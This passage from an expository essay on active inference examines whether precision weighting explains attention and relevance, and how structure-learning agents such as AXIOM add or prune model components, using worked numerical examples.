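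Novicky and colleagues link the three precisions to the brain chemicals acetylcholine, noradrenaline and dopamine, though they call these pairings vast oversimplifications.

### Attention as precision weighting

Friston proposed in 2009 that "attention is simply the process of optimizing precision during hierarchical inference". He pictures the brain as a hierarchy of levels, in which each level predicts the activity of the one below and only prediction errors travel upwards. On this account, attending to something means increasing the gain on its prediction errors so that they count for more in revising beliefs. Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, supported the idea with simulations of attention to a place and of competition between stimuli. The philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark then adopted it as part of a general theory of the mind.

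The standard illustration is a task devised by the psychologist Michael Posner, in which an arrow on a screen points to where a target will probably appear. People detect the target faster there. According to the theory, they have learned that after an arrow, errors from that place are reliable, so they raise the gain on those errors in advance. Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, found support for such a change of gain in magnetic recordings from the brain. A sudden bang, by contrast, attracts attention because background noise usually changes slowly, so people have learned that an abrupt signal is likely to mean something.

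Clark (2013), in *The many faces of precision*, extends the idea beyond perception. Errors with very low precision have almost no effect on the rest of the brain, so changing the weights changes which areas influence which. This could explain how people imagine an action without performing it. In this theory, a person moves by predicting the sensations of moving and then making the prediction come true. To imagine reaching for a cup, the brain would lower the precision of errors about the arm's position, and the rest of the model could then predict what would follow.

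*Reclaiming saliency* (2022) treats attention in this sense and deciding where to look as separate but linked processes. Expected information gain determines where the agent looks, and precision determines how much it believes what it finds there.

### Looking for lost keys

The philosophers Ransom and Fazelpour accept that the theory works for attention to a place but argue that it fails for attention to a feature. Their earlier conference paper, *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, gives the example of someone searching for lost keys. The searcher doesn't know where the keys are, so no place should get extra precision. The expectation must instead concern the keys themselves, as in "this item is my keys". But errors arise where predictions fail, so the lamp and the sofa would produce large errors and the keys hardly any. Turning up the gain on these errors would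 draw attention to everything except the keys.

Clark had already answered a similar objection with the example of looking for a four-leaf clover. In his account, the brain raises the gain on cells that respond to the clover's shape, those cells provisionally detect one, and the eyes then move to it. Ransom and Fazelpour ask how the provisional detection happens if only prediction errors travel upwards. A rough first impression of the scene could guide the search, but it would be limited to shapes and layout and might itself depend on ordinary bottom-up detection. They note that Guided Search, an established model of visual search, combines maps of where each feature is present, which carry information about the features and not only about failed predictions.

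In a reply published with the conference paper, Hohwy argues that the weights must sum to one. When the searcher gives more weight to errors about keys, other errors get less, so the surprising sofa counts for little. He adds that the struggle between the two may be why looking for Waldo, the character in a striped shirt who hides in crowded picture books, is so tiring. In another reply, Carolyn Dicey Jennings suggests that the brain tests two hypotheses at once, "this is it" and "this is not it". The second is rarely wrong, so its errors would be more precise. Ransom and Fazelpour object that her version would draw attention to a place and repel it at the same time. They add that if the searcher looks for red stripes everywhere, a yellow patch still produces a larger error than the stripes do.

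This last objection seems to depend on the searcher predicting stripes everywhere. If Waldo could be in any of a hundred places on a page, a well-calibrated searcher would give his stripes about a 1% chance of being at each one. Cells that signal errors about stripes would then respond strongly where Waldo is and hardly at all to a yellow patch, so turning up their gain would pick him out. The searcher wouldn't need a separate idea of "not Waldo" for this.

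Fazelpour raised a deeper worry in the same discussion. Someone looking for Waldo turns up the gain on stripes because of the task, even though stripes may be no less noisy a signal than yellow patches. If the task sets the gain, expected precision explains little about where attention goes. Hohwy answered that people's tasks probably tend to involve fairly precise stimuli. That may be true, but it would not explain why people look for one precise stimulus rather than another.

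Danger raises the same difficulty. A hiker who hears a rustle in a bush should attend to it because it might be a cougar, even though it is almost certainly the wind. Someone who walks past a yard where a fierce dog appears one day in twenty will check the yard every time. Hohwy replied that uncertainty about when the dog will appear calls for this attention, since the walker would have no reason to look on the other days if the dog came exactly every twentieth day. His reply is correct but incomplete, because people would pay less attention to an equally unpredictable cat, which they are less concerned to avoid. An active-inference agent can represent what it wants to avoid as a preference, separately from precision.

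The theory also has trouble explaining why someone decides to attend to one thing rather than another. Looking at a wall gives a more precise signal from the wall, but the same is true of a lamp or a piece of lint, so expected precision cannot explain the choice. Clark (2017), in *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, replies that the theory appeals to a changing set of beliefs, not to the unexplained desire its critics assume. Ransom and Fazelpour answer that restating any explanation in the theory's terms afterwards is easier than deriving new predictions from the theory. They also point out that people can shift attention without moving their eyes, in which case the supposed belief has no error about the body's position to remove.

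So precision weighting may describe how attention works once it has a target, without explaining how that target is selected. Whether it could explain relevance is a further question.

### Letting causes in and shutting them out

Precision can widen or narrow what an agent believes in, depending on where it is high. Suppose the robot assigns a 5% probability to a lodger having moved in upstairs. It would hear footsteps on 80% of nights if there were a lodger, and on 20% if there weren't, when a resident gets up for water. It hears footsteps three nights in a row. With a sensory precision of 1, the probability of a lodger rises to 77%. With a precision of 0.25, it rises to only 13%, and the robot keeps treating the footsteps as noise.

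A firm prior belief has a similar effect. If the robot had started with a 0.1% probability that there was a lodger, the three nights would have raised it to only 6%, even at a sensory precision of 1.

An agent that gives its senses too much precision infers causes that don't exist. At a precision of 4, a single night of footsteps would make the robot 93% sure it has a lodger, even though it should hear footsteps one night in five without one. Hohwy makes the related point that a walker who leans towards false alarms and never checks them may end up believing there is a dangerous dog in every back yard.

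In this example, the robot's model already included the lodger as a possibility. If it didn't, the lodger's probability would stay at zero whatever the precision. High precision can still help indirectly, because the robot keeps registering footsteps that its model doesn't predict, and a process that revises the model could use these errors. With low precision, the robot would discount the errors before any such process could use them.

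Precision also affects what a curious agent looks at. For the thermometers, the expected information gain from one reading is ½ ln(1 + π_o/π_p), which is 0.80 nats for the good one and 0.11 for the poor one. A robot whose model wrongly treats faces as a noisy signal therefore expects to learn little from them, so it looks elsewhere and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. It can correct the mistake if it is unsure how noisy faces are and its objective includes novelty, the expected information about the model's own parameters. Looking at a few faces would then be worthwhile because it would help show how noisy they are.

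### Three bodily needs and a fixed budget

Hohwy's rule that weights sum to one follows from Bayes' rule when the signals concern the same quantity. If an agent estimates a room's temperature from a prior of precision 1 and two thermometers of precision 4, the weights are 11% for the prior and 44% for each thermometer. If the first thermometer's precision rises to 16, the second one's weight falls to 19%, although it is as accurate as before. The weight of a thermometer in the kitchen would not change, because it measures a different temperature. Attention to one thing reduces attention to an unrelated thing only if the agent also has a limited amount of precision to share out.

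*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent with such a limit. The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with one food tile and one water tile, and it has to manage hunger, thirst and oxygen. Its food and water reserves fall by one level per step. Drinking puts it under water, where it loses two levels of oxygen per step, and it regains one per step on land. It dies if its food, water or oxygen runs out. The agent knows the map, plans three steps ahead and receives a noisy signal about each need.

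In this study, precision is the probability that a signal reports the correct one of six levels, not an inverse variance. The probabilities for hunger, thirst and oxygen always add up to 1.95, and in the baseline condition each is 0.65. With precision routing, the need that the agent believes is most urgent gets 0.9 and the other two get 0.525, so a thirsty agent gets a clearer signal about thirst and vaguer ones about hunger and oxygen. A third condition leaves precision unchanged and strengthens the agent's preference for water when it is thirsty and for food when it is hungry. A fourth condition combines both methods.

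Each condition ran on eleven layouts of the grid, with eight random seeds per layout. Baseline agents survived for 56% of an episode on average, or about 67 of 120 steps. Precision routing raised this to 83%, stronger preferences alone to 67%, and the combination to 94%. The gain from preferences alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The results on the eleven layouts probably overestimate the benefit of precision routing, because the researchers had chosen those layouts in an earlier task to show differences between agents that respond to urgency and agents that don't. On 72 new layouts, picked without looking at how the agents fared, precision routing improved survival by 8 to 15 percentage points (95% interval), compared with 27 on the original ones. Preferences improved it by 8 points, and the two methods together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

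The fixed total also does not keep the amount of information constant. If the six levels are equally likely beforehand, three signals at 0.65 provide 1.74 nats in all, while one at 0.9 and two at 0.525 provide 1.98. Routing therefore gives the agent more information as well as redistributing it. The extra information is unlikely to fully explain the improved survival, because survival also improved on the six layouts where the researchers tested a version in which the agent changed only its own weighting and the body's signals stayed at 0.65.

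The agents also learned how their signals relate to their needs, and the two methods affected this learning differently. Agents with stronger preferences kept their needs further from the lethal limits, so the share of hunger, thirst and oxygen levels they experienced was 7 to 12 percentage points lower than in the baseline. Their model of the body was worse when averaged over all levels but slightly better on the levels they visited. Precision routing caused no comparable loss, and on the 72 new layouts it slightly widened the range of levels the agents experienced.

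This widening was a by-product, because Grimbly and colleagues left novelty out of the agents' objective and no agent acted in order to improve its model. The agents also could not discover new needs. The simulation is based on an earlier one that also included fatigue, which the researchers removed. If they had left fatigue in the body but given the agent no signal for it, the agent could have shifted its precision among hunger, thirst and oxygen indefinitely without assigning any to fatigue.

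## Whether precision weighting explains relevance

Precision weighting let a simulated agent shift attention between hunger, thirst and oxygen, but the researchers had put those three needs into its model. Some theorists claim more broadly that precision explains, wholly or largely, how agents pick out what matters without checking everything they know. If they are right, active inference can answer the relevance problem, and an agent built on it might also work out which of the many things missing from its model are worth adding.

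### From priors to precision to action

Linson, Clark and colleagues (2018) address the frame problem in *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception*. In *Framing the predictive mind*, Reynolds (2024), a philosopher critical of the approach, reports that they claim active inference "dissolves" the problem. On their account, the frame problem is a problem only for theories in which a mind takes in an input, computes something and then produces an action. An active-inference agent has expectations before any input arrives, and these limit what it needs to consider.

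Linson and colleagues give the example of someone visiting a university for the first time. She expects lecture halls, offices and a café because other universities have them. If she wants coffee, she can read the signs or ask a passer-by, and she doesn't have to consider whether the campus has a harbour. Expectations are also nested. Someone's certainty that they will not miss next week's dinner party shapes many of their shorter-term beliefs. It makes the bus timetable matter on the evening of the party, though the timetable didn't matter the day before.

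Reynolds says that Linson and colleagues think these nested priors deal with relevance, while the probabilities in the agent's model deal with the older, logical frame problem. The second part is plausible because a probabilistic model can give each object a high chance of staying as it was, and lower that chance only where an action affects the object.

Priors can't fully explain relevance, because much of what is likely isn't worth thinking about. The visitor is almost certain that the café has a floor, for example. Precision also matters, because it determines which of her failed expectations she takes seriously. Jakob Hohwy, quoted by Reynolds, says that precision weighting makes predictive processing sensitive to context because it lets a system allow for noise, ambiguity and change.

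Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and John Vervaeke gave precision a bigger role in their 2022 paper on predictive processing and relevance realization, which is Vervaeke and others' name for the process by which a living thing picks out what matters to it. According to the host of *Exploring the Mind*, an interview with Vervaeke, they propose that trade-offs in precision weighting are central to our ability to ignore things intelligently. Reynolds lists a basic trade-off between efficiency and resilience, which gives rise to three more: exploring or exploiting, specialising or generalising, and focusing or diversifying. In a talk, *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, Vervaeke described the two theories as converging on a solution to the frame problem.

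The precision of plans, γ, shows how such a trade-off might work. When γ is high, the campus visitor takes the best route she knows to the café, but as it falls she becomes more likely to try an unfamiliar path. Similarly, an agent focuses when it gives one signal most of its precision and diversifies when it spreads it evenly across signals.

The last part of the case is that relevance depends on action. Linson and colleagues describe someone who is tired from sitting in a stuffy room and would prefer fresh air. The plan to go outside makes the doorknob matter. For them, the doorknob offers "a relatively sure bet" for opening the door until the person learns that the door is locked, even though it looks the same. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) also put action at the centre in *Generating meaning*. They argue that a living organism's model is tied to its body and its world because the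 model has to control what the organism will sense as a result of acting. The passively learned models of generative AI systems do not have to do this.

### A clear view of the wallpaper

The difficulty with giving precision the main role is that it measures reliability, and a reliable signal can be irrelevant. Rizos (2026), in *Memory formation as selection*, a conceptual article by an independent researcher, keeps the two apart. Salience, in his usage, is how much something matters to the system, and precision is how reliable the system estimates it to be. The two may interact when a brain decides what to learn from, but neither can stand in for the other. (This is not the "salience" of active inference, which is a kind of expected information.)

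Suppose a guest wakes at night in a hotel room she has never seen in the light. She switches on the lamp and sees the wallpaper clearly. There may also be a faint smell of burning. Her view of the wallpaper is by far the more reliable signal, but it is useless to her if the hotel is on fire.

This room is new to her, so a defender of precision can't reply that her model already predicts the wallpaper, which would leave no prediction error for a high precision to amplify. Say the hotel uses two wallpapers equally often, and one look tells her which it is with 99% accuracy. She thinks there is a 5% chance of a fire. She would smell burning 70% of the time if there were one, and 20% otherwise, because the kitchen is downstairs. She has time to examine one thing before she goes back to sleep or goes outside.

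Active inference can weigh this choice using her preferences. Suppose a quiet night in bed has a penalty of 0, going outside has a penalty of 1 nat and staying in a burning hotel has a penalty of 10. If she looks at the wallpaper, she will stay in bed whichever pattern she sees, with an expected penalty of 0.5. If she sniffs the air and smells burning, the chance of a fire rises to 16% and she goes outside. If she smells nothing, it falls to 2% and she stays. The expected penalty of sniffing is 0.38. The scores in the table include information only from the one thing she examines, and lower scores are better.

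| In nats | Look at the wallpaper | Sniff the air |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Expected cost in preferences | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| **Expected free energy** | **−0.14** | **0.35** |
| Expected cost if preferences are ten times as strong | 5.00 | 3.75 |
| **Expected free energy if preferences are ten times as strong** | **4.36** | **3.72** |

With the original preferences, she looks at the wallpaper. These preferences are already strong, since a difference of 10 nats means that she rates a quiet night about 22,000 times as highly as being caught in a fire. They would have to be about five times as strong before she sniffed the air first. If the room had a hundred unfamiliar details like the wallpaper and she kept choosing this way, she would examine all hundred before checking for smoke. Dennett's robot R2D1, which was still listing implications to ignore when the bomb went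 off, had much the same problem.

The best reply is that preferences and planned action explain the relevance that precision doesn't. The wallpaper can't change what she does, so looking at it saves her nothing. Sniffing the air saves 0.125 nats on average, because it sometimes gets her out of bed. A planner that scored only preferences, but considered how each observation would change its next move, would sniff however strong or weak its preferences were. Precision still matters. Sniffing would save nothing if she were as likely to smell burning without a fire as with one, and 0.38 nats if the smell occurred on 95% of nights with a fire and 5% of nights without one.

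I think that reply succeeds for this case, but it comes at a price.

It explains relevance by the agent's preferences and plans, scaled by reliability, so it gives up the idea that relevance simply is precision weighting. It also shows that curiosity can work against relevance, since the information term drew the guest to the wallpaper. Linson and colleagues' account already includes preferences and plans, so it can accommodate this change more easily than an account that identifies relevance with precision.

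### Where the hypotheses come from

The calculation for the hotel guest began with a short list: two things to examine, two things to do and one danger. Reynolds's main objection, which applies to lists like this, is that Bayes' rule doesn't explain why an agent has its particular hypotheses and not any of indefinitely many others.

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce used the word abduction for coming up with a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact. Reynolds's example is Sherlock Holmes in "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", who notices a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake. Holmes can rule out many other explanations at once because he knows what bodies can and can't do. Reynolds, following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, thinks people draw this kind of knowledge from having a body and skills of their own. He objects that Hohwy, Friston and others treat abduction and Bayesian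 inference as the same thing without showing that they are. Linson and Clark, in a later paper with Jay Schulkin, describe abduction as a form of Bayesian model selection. Reynolds answers that Peirce's abduction was never about finding the optimal hypothesis. Model selection also starts from models that have already been proposed.

A partial answer to this objection is that a model doesn't have to list its hypotheses one by one. If it represents 50 possible attackers, 20 ways into a locked room and 10 ways of killing someone, their combinations give it 10,000 explanations, and the snake in the ventilator can be one of them. Abduction is then a search through these combinations, and with a good prior, seeing a ventilator would raise the probability of any attacker small enough to crawl through it.

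The search may still be too long. Reynolds cites arguments that computing abduction is extremely difficult and perhaps intractable. He adds that predictive processing can't easily shorten the search by sealing some information off from the rest, because its models are holistic. Holistic models may help an agent notice unexpected connections, but they bring back the worry that the agent will never finish thinking. Recombining the parts of a model also adds no new parts, so a model that doesn't represent snakes can't come to represent them by rearranging what it represents about ventilators.

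The same question arises for actions. Someone mending a fence hears the washing machine finish and realises that the clothes need hanging out, although nothing about mending the fence made laundry one of the options. Dreyfus argued that a machine that picks out relevant features to recognise its context needs a wider context to tell it which features are relevant, and then a wider one still. Reynolds suspects that the general-purpose plans of active inference run into this regress. He also cites Kathryn Nave's point that people see the particular throw that would work from where they are standing, rather than choosing between "eat" and "throw" in the abstract. A fixed list of plans is unlikely to include that particular throw.

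Linson and colleagues explain skill by reinterpreting the five stages through which, according to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a novice who follows rules becomes an expert who simply sees what to do. In their view, the expert has a highly developed model of the activity and exploits the most predictable steps towards the goal, much as someone crossing a fast river looks for the stones that stay above the water. A cyclist who tries a penny-farthing can reuse most of what they know, and the first skateboarders adapted the movements of surfing. These examples show how an agent could extend an old skill to a new situation, but not how the surfers came to see a pavement as something like a wave.

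The two sides also disagree about habit. Reynolds quotes Linson and colleagues, who describe habits as "context-free responses", in which a person goes through the motions. He thinks this is wrong about skilled habits, because a master chess player's habits let them see the important part of the board under time pressure. If habits are flexible in that way, they should be part of the explanation of relevance rather than treated as cases that don't need one.

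Reynolds also asks whether calling relevance precision weighting explains relevance or merely renames it, and he worries that precision is becoming "a magic modulator". Lowering the precision of its cameras in poor light would help a driverless car, but the account runs into trouble when the car meets something new, such as a kangaroo. If the kangaroo matters because its errors have high precision, and its errors have high precision because it matters, we still have no explanation of why the car should attend to it. Reynolds accepts that the trade-offs described by Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke limit what an organism can find relevant, but says they do not supply the options to choose from or determine when to switch between strategies.

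The charge of circularity is strong against the claim that relevance and precision are the same thing. It is much weaker against the hotel guest's reasoning, because the preferences there come from outside the precision weights. Reynolds's other test, a robot built on these principles that solves problems flexibly in the real world, would be less decisive than he suggests, because its designers might have supplied the hypotheses. A flexible machine built on different principles would not be evidence for or against precision.

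*What active inference still can't do* (2025) is more critical than Reynolds, who recommends staying agnostic. It concludes that a recent active-inference account that claims to solve the relevance problem does not explain how agents manage it, and that earlier attempts within the theory also fail. Because it reaches the same conclusion about every other framework in cognitive science, it gives reason to doubt that active inference explains all of cognition, but it doesn't support any rival framework.

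### Where the preferences come from

If preferences explain much of what is relevant to an agent, the theory needs to explain where they come from. A designer can write them in, as in the simulation of hunger and thirst, but then the designer decides what matters to the agent. Kiverstein and colleagues want agents that generate their own needs and goals.

They start from two features of living things, which they call autonomy and adaptivity. An organism is autonomous because it keeps rebuilding itself out of processes that depend on one another, and it falls apart if those processes stop. It is adaptive because it adjusts its behaviour before it reaches the limits of what it can survive. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison does both, and some things are good or bad for it whether or not anyone observes it. On this view, the bacterium meets the world as a place of food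 and danger from the start, so it doesn't have to add relevance to neutral information.

Machines that maintain themselves in this way have been hard to build, so Kiverstein and colleagues turn to sensorimotor autonomy. Here an agent acquires patterns of movement and perception that keep themselves going, much as a habit does, and these patterns give it something to protect. They think active inference could supply the mathematics, but only the kind in which an agent selects actions by their expected free energy, as a simulated bacterium did when it learned to move towards food. A looser kind also applies to two swinging pendulums that fall into step, which can be described as inferring each other's states although nobody thinks a pendulum cares about anything.

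Critics they discuss doubt that even this is enough. Some argue that living things go through changes that open up new ways of behaving, such as metamorphosis or learning to use a tool, whereas a system that keeps returning to a steady state keeps no trace of its history. Others argue that the mathematics fits only systems whose exchange with their surroundings is symmetrical, while an agent and its world act on each other in different ways. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems visit their stable states without ever settling in one, and that these could carry a history. They acknowledge that no one has yet built the models that would show this. They conclude that the free-energy principle needs the theory of living agency to solve the problem of meaning, which Reynolds reads as a concession that it can't solve the problem alone. According to Reynolds, they also accept that most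 versions of active inference specify the search space in advance.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that an algorithm cannot fully capture how organisms find what is relevant. They distinguish small worlds, such as board games, where every problem has a definite form, from large worlds, where problems are ill-defined and clues are scarce and misleading. In a large world, an organism has to turn a vague difficulty into a definite problem before it can reason about it. They hold that an algorithm is always confined to a small world, because it can deal only with problems that its rules encode, explicitly or implicitly.

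What matters also depends on the creature. A paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but the paramecium has to drill through something like syrup, while the porpoise has to deal with flow and drag. Each one's environment depends on both the animal and its surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues think that an organism manages its large world through competition among its strategies, in a process similar to natural selection, and that its goals ultimately come from the fact that it can die. On their view, the relevance problem doesn't arise for a system that wants nothing.

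The argument depends heavily on the word "implicitly", because a learning program's rules can encode a great many problems that its programmers never thought of. In the extreme case of AIXI, the small world is as large as the computable one. AIXI escapes the relevance problem only because it has unlimited time to check everything, and Jaeger and colleagues are concerned with limited beings. The example therefore doesn't refute them, but it suggests that the size of an algorithm's world is a matter of degree. They also distinguish between simulating a process and being one, and accept that algorithms can approximate parts of what organisms do. A good enough approximation might be all that matters for whether a robot will start to keep track of the residents' moods.

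Vervaeke co-wrote both this paper and the 2022 one on precision. The papers are consistent if precision trade-offs are a partial model of how living things find what matters, but they conflict if precision weighting is supposed to be a procedure a machine could run to get the same result.

### What each answer means for a growing model

A model that lacks a variable can be extended in indefinitely many ways. Suppose the household robot records 20 yes-or-no facts about every evening, including the weather, the day of the week, whether the front door slammed and whether the cat was in. Any set of these facts might be signs of a hidden cause of the missing cups, and there are more than a million possible sets. If the robot could tell in advance which sets were likely to matter, it would try a resident's mood early and might never consider the cat. It would then expand its model selectively,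 where a new variable would change what it does. A solution to the relevance problem would add this selectivity to a drive for information.

Such a robot would still cover less than a pure information seeker, because an agent that is good at relevance deliberately ignores most things. It would never learn which wallpaper the hotel had used, whereas the information seeker would eventually learn that and everything else within reach. Solving the relevance problem would therefore help an agent expand its model, but it would also give the agent reasons to keep its coverage small, unless its preferences happened to take it to many different places.

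If the problem is unsolved, something other than the agent's reasoning sets the range of its model. In most active-inference simulations, the designer sets it by fixing the list of states, observations and plans. In animals, the body partly sets it. Evolution has given each species expectations that suit its surroundings, and new skills bring new things within reach, so a child who learns to climb begins to notice branches. Kiverstein and colleagues would expect a machine's range to widen similarly if it had habits and needs of its own to maintain. Jaeger and colleagues would expect a machine to remain inside the world its rules define, however far its designers extend them.

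Engineers do not have to wait for philosophers to agree on whether precision weighting explains relevance. An agent may only need to generate a few candidate variables with little computation, try them, and keep the ones that improve prediction or change a decision. It will sometimes miss the variable that matters, as people do. Whether this method widens the agent's model depends on where the candidates come from and how the agent tests them. Researchers have built active-inference agents that both generate and test candidates.

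## Active-inference models that can add new variables

An agent that can add variables needs a way to tell when a larger model is better than a smaller one. It can use Bayes' rule to compare whole models, although the rule cannot add a missing hypothesis to a model. Researchers call this comparison of models structure learning.

The evidence for a model is the probability it gave to all the data in advance, averaged over every value its unknown parameters might have had. With exact inference, its logarithm splits into two parts:

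ln P(o | m) = accuracy − complexity

where o stands for the data and m for the model. These are the two parts of variational free energy with their signs reversed: how well the agent's beliefs explain the data, and how far it had to change them. The model with the most evidence is therefore the one with the lowest free energy. An extra state usually improves accuracy, but it brings more parameters to learn, and that raises complexity.

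### A third person on the doormat

Suppose the household robot has a doormat that weighs whoever steps on it. Its model has two clusters of readings, one for each resident, with centres at 60 and 80 kg. Coats and bags give each cluster a standard deviation of 4 kg. A lodger whose readings average 75 kg moves in, and this time the robot's model contains no lodger. The robot can treat the new readings as the heavier resident on light days or add a third cluster. If it adds one, it has to learn its centre, starting from a vague belief of 70 kg, give or take 20.

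| Lodger's readings | Gain in accuracy (nats) | Complexity (nats) | Change in log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.18 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.51 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.70 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 1.84 | +0.79 |
| 10 | 7.31 | 2.30 | +5.02 |

The third cluster is worth adding from the third reading. Each reading improves the fit by about 0.78 nats, while complexity grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings, so a real difference eventually justifies the extra cluster. This can take many readings, about 130 for a lodger who averaged 79 kg. If the robot's prior odds against a third person were 20 to 1, the gain in fit would have to exceed the added complexity by 3 nats, and the robot would add the cluster at the eighth reading.

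The table leaves out one difficulty, which is that the robot would also have to work out which readings belong together.

### Taking parts away

The robot could instead start with three clusters and check whether it needs them all. Bayesian model reduction is a shortcut for this check. The agent fits the full model once, then uses its beliefs before and after learning to calculate how much evidence a simpler model would have had. Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, describe the method as a generalisation of an older statistical ratio that is easy to apply to the doormat.

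In the simpler model, the third cluster's centre is 80 kg, the same as the heavier resident's. The full model starts with a probability density of 0.0176 per kilogram at 80 kg. After two readings the density there is 0.0272, or 1.54 times the original, so the evidence favours merging the clusters. After three it is 0.0152, or 0.86 times the original, so the evidence favours keeping them apart. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.43 and −0.15, which match the figures in the table with the signs reversed. The robot can make this comparison without fitting the two-cluster model.

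Reduction can only produce models that the full model already contains, so an agent that relies on it must start with a model large enough to cover everything it will encounter.

In a 2017 paper on curiosity and insight, Friston and colleagues used reduction to simulate someone suddenly seeing the rule behind a puzzle. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* uses the same puzzle. The agent faces three balls, each red, green or blue, and has to name a colour. If the centre ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. The agent can look at only one ball at a time, and nobody tells it the rule.

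In addition to salience (information gain about states) and novelty (information gain about parameters), the agent now values information about which model is right. Suppose it has narrowed the candidates to the true rule and "always name the left colour". When the centre ball is red, both rules give the same answer, so the trial cannot distinguish them. When it is blue and the outer balls differ, one answer shows which rule is right and provides up to 0.69 nats of information. In the simulation, a correct answer is worth 2 nats more than no answer and a wrong one 6 nats less. An agent that cared only about its next answer would guess when it was at least 75% sure. Counting the information about the rules lowers that threshold to 67%.

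This goes further than the curiosity in most active-inference models, because it leads the agent to test the structure of its own model by experiment. But the agent starts with a working model of the balls, its gaze and its choices, plus a set of candidate rules that the researchers limited by assuming certain symmetries. It finds the right rule by eliminating the others. The researchers call this a partial solution to the harder problem of discovering a rule without any prior information.

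Other simulations of insight work the same way. In *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, an agent sorts cards by a rule it has to find, and its confidence jumps when reduction replaces its model with a simpler one. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* also treats insight as model reduction, and notes that agents explore less as they become more certain. Such an insight can therefore improve an agent's predictions while making it less curious.

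### Spare slots for unfamiliar animals

Smith and colleagues combined growth with pruning. Their simulated agent saw eight kinds of animal, each big or small, grey or colourful, and with either wings or gills. A hawk, for example, was big and grey with wings, and a parrot was big and colourful with wings. The agent's model had eight slots for them. A slot for a familiar animal predicted that animal's features, and a spare slot gave every feature a probability of about 50%.

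The agent uses a spare slot when no familiar slot explains an animal better. A spare slot gives each of an animal's three features a probability of 0.5, so any animal gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. A parrot shares two of the three features that the hawk slot predicts. If the hawk slot predicts each feature with 95% confidence, it gives the parrot 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.045, so the agent assigns the parrot to the spare slot, which gradually takes on the parrot's features. If the hawk slot were only 80% confident, it would give the parrot 0.128, and the agent would classify the parrot as an unusual hawk.

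The simulations gave a similar result. The agent watched 2,000 animals without being told what they were, and the researchers then tested whether it could name them. With one unfamiliar kind of animal, it reached 100% accuracy after about 50 animals. With two, it averaged 98.75% at the end. When all four birds were unfamiliar, it scored above 92% in six of eight runs. In the other two it scored 72.5% because it had missed one kind, for instance by learning only that there are large birds. When it knew nothing about any animal, it averaged 81%.

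In one test, the agent already knew seven kinds and saw only those for 80 trials, and it left its spare slot empty. It then saw hawks for 20 trials and learned them.

Pruning was less reliable. Smith and colleagues presented a new agent with between two and seven kinds of animal, 250 times each, and then used reduction to decide how many slots to keep. They ran each condition 100 times.

| Kinds shown | Runs that kept the right number | Most common number kept |
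|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 7 |
| 6 | 69 | 6 |
| 5 | 80 | 5 |
| 4 | 45 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |

When there were three kinds of animal, the agent usually merged two of them into a broader one, such as "colourful fish". With two kinds, one bird and one fish, it spread each across two or three slots and never merged those slots, so its model had four or five states but could tell only two kinds apart. When the researchers gave the agent the correct features of every animal and let it learn only how often each appeared, reduction chose the right number of kinds every time. The errors therefore came mostly from what the agent had learned before it pruned.

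Smith and colleagues call this "effective" expansion because the number of slots never changes and the agent only starts using more of them. The experiment also provides little evidence about curiosity. The agent could only watch during learning, so its model grew because the researchers showed it new animals. A spare slot might attract a curious agent, since the agent knows least about it, but this one could not search for unfamiliar animals.

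### AXIOM, a game model that grows as it plays

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that chooses its own actions. Researchers at the AI company VERSES and several universities built it to learn simple video games from the screen image. Its world model has four parts, and each can grow.

| Part | What a new component stands for | Most components allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | an object on the screen | 32 |
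| Identities | a type of object, defined by colour and shape | 32 |
| Transitions | a pattern of motion, such as falling or bouncing | 500 |
| Recurrent part | a situation, such as a ball near a paddle, and the motion and reward that go with it | 5,000 |

For each new data point, AXIOM compares how well its best existing component explains it with how well an empty component would. It adds a component if the empty one does better, after an adjustment that the designers set to make growth easier or harder.

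This rule judges each observation by itself, so it behaves differently from the comparison in the doormat example. With no adjustment, one reading of 75 kg fits the heavier resident's cluster better than an empty one, and the robot adds nothing, however many such readings it gets. A reading between about 67 and 73 kg starts a third cluster immediately. The lodger would produce one roughly every fourth time. The heavier resident would also produce one by chance about once in 28 times, so the robot would eventually invent a lodger even if nobody had moved in. (In AXIOM many components also shift as they learn, which changes the numbers.)

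The researchers therefore let AXIOM prune as well. Every 500 frames, it uses data generated from its own model to test merging pairs of components in the recurrent part, and it keeps a merger if the model evidence does not fall. Merging also helps it generalise. For example, after losing points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, it can merge those events and predict the same loss along the whole edge.

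The researchers compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, the version of Dreamer that learned to collect diamonds from scratch, and with BBF, an agent that learns without a world model. Each played ten games for 10,000 steps, with ten random seeds. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games and tied for the highest in two more. In Gold, where the player collects coins and avoids dogs, it scored 190, against −26 for BBF and −21 for DreamerV3. It came last in Cross and Drive, though the paper states that it did at least as well as the others in every game. The games use plain single-colour shapes, which suit a model built from objects, so the results are stronger evidence about AXIOM's starting assumptions than about growth in general.

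Tests that removed one feature at a time are more informative. Without merging, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, another game with free movement. Merging can thus increase coverage, because one general component makes predictions about places the agent has never visited.

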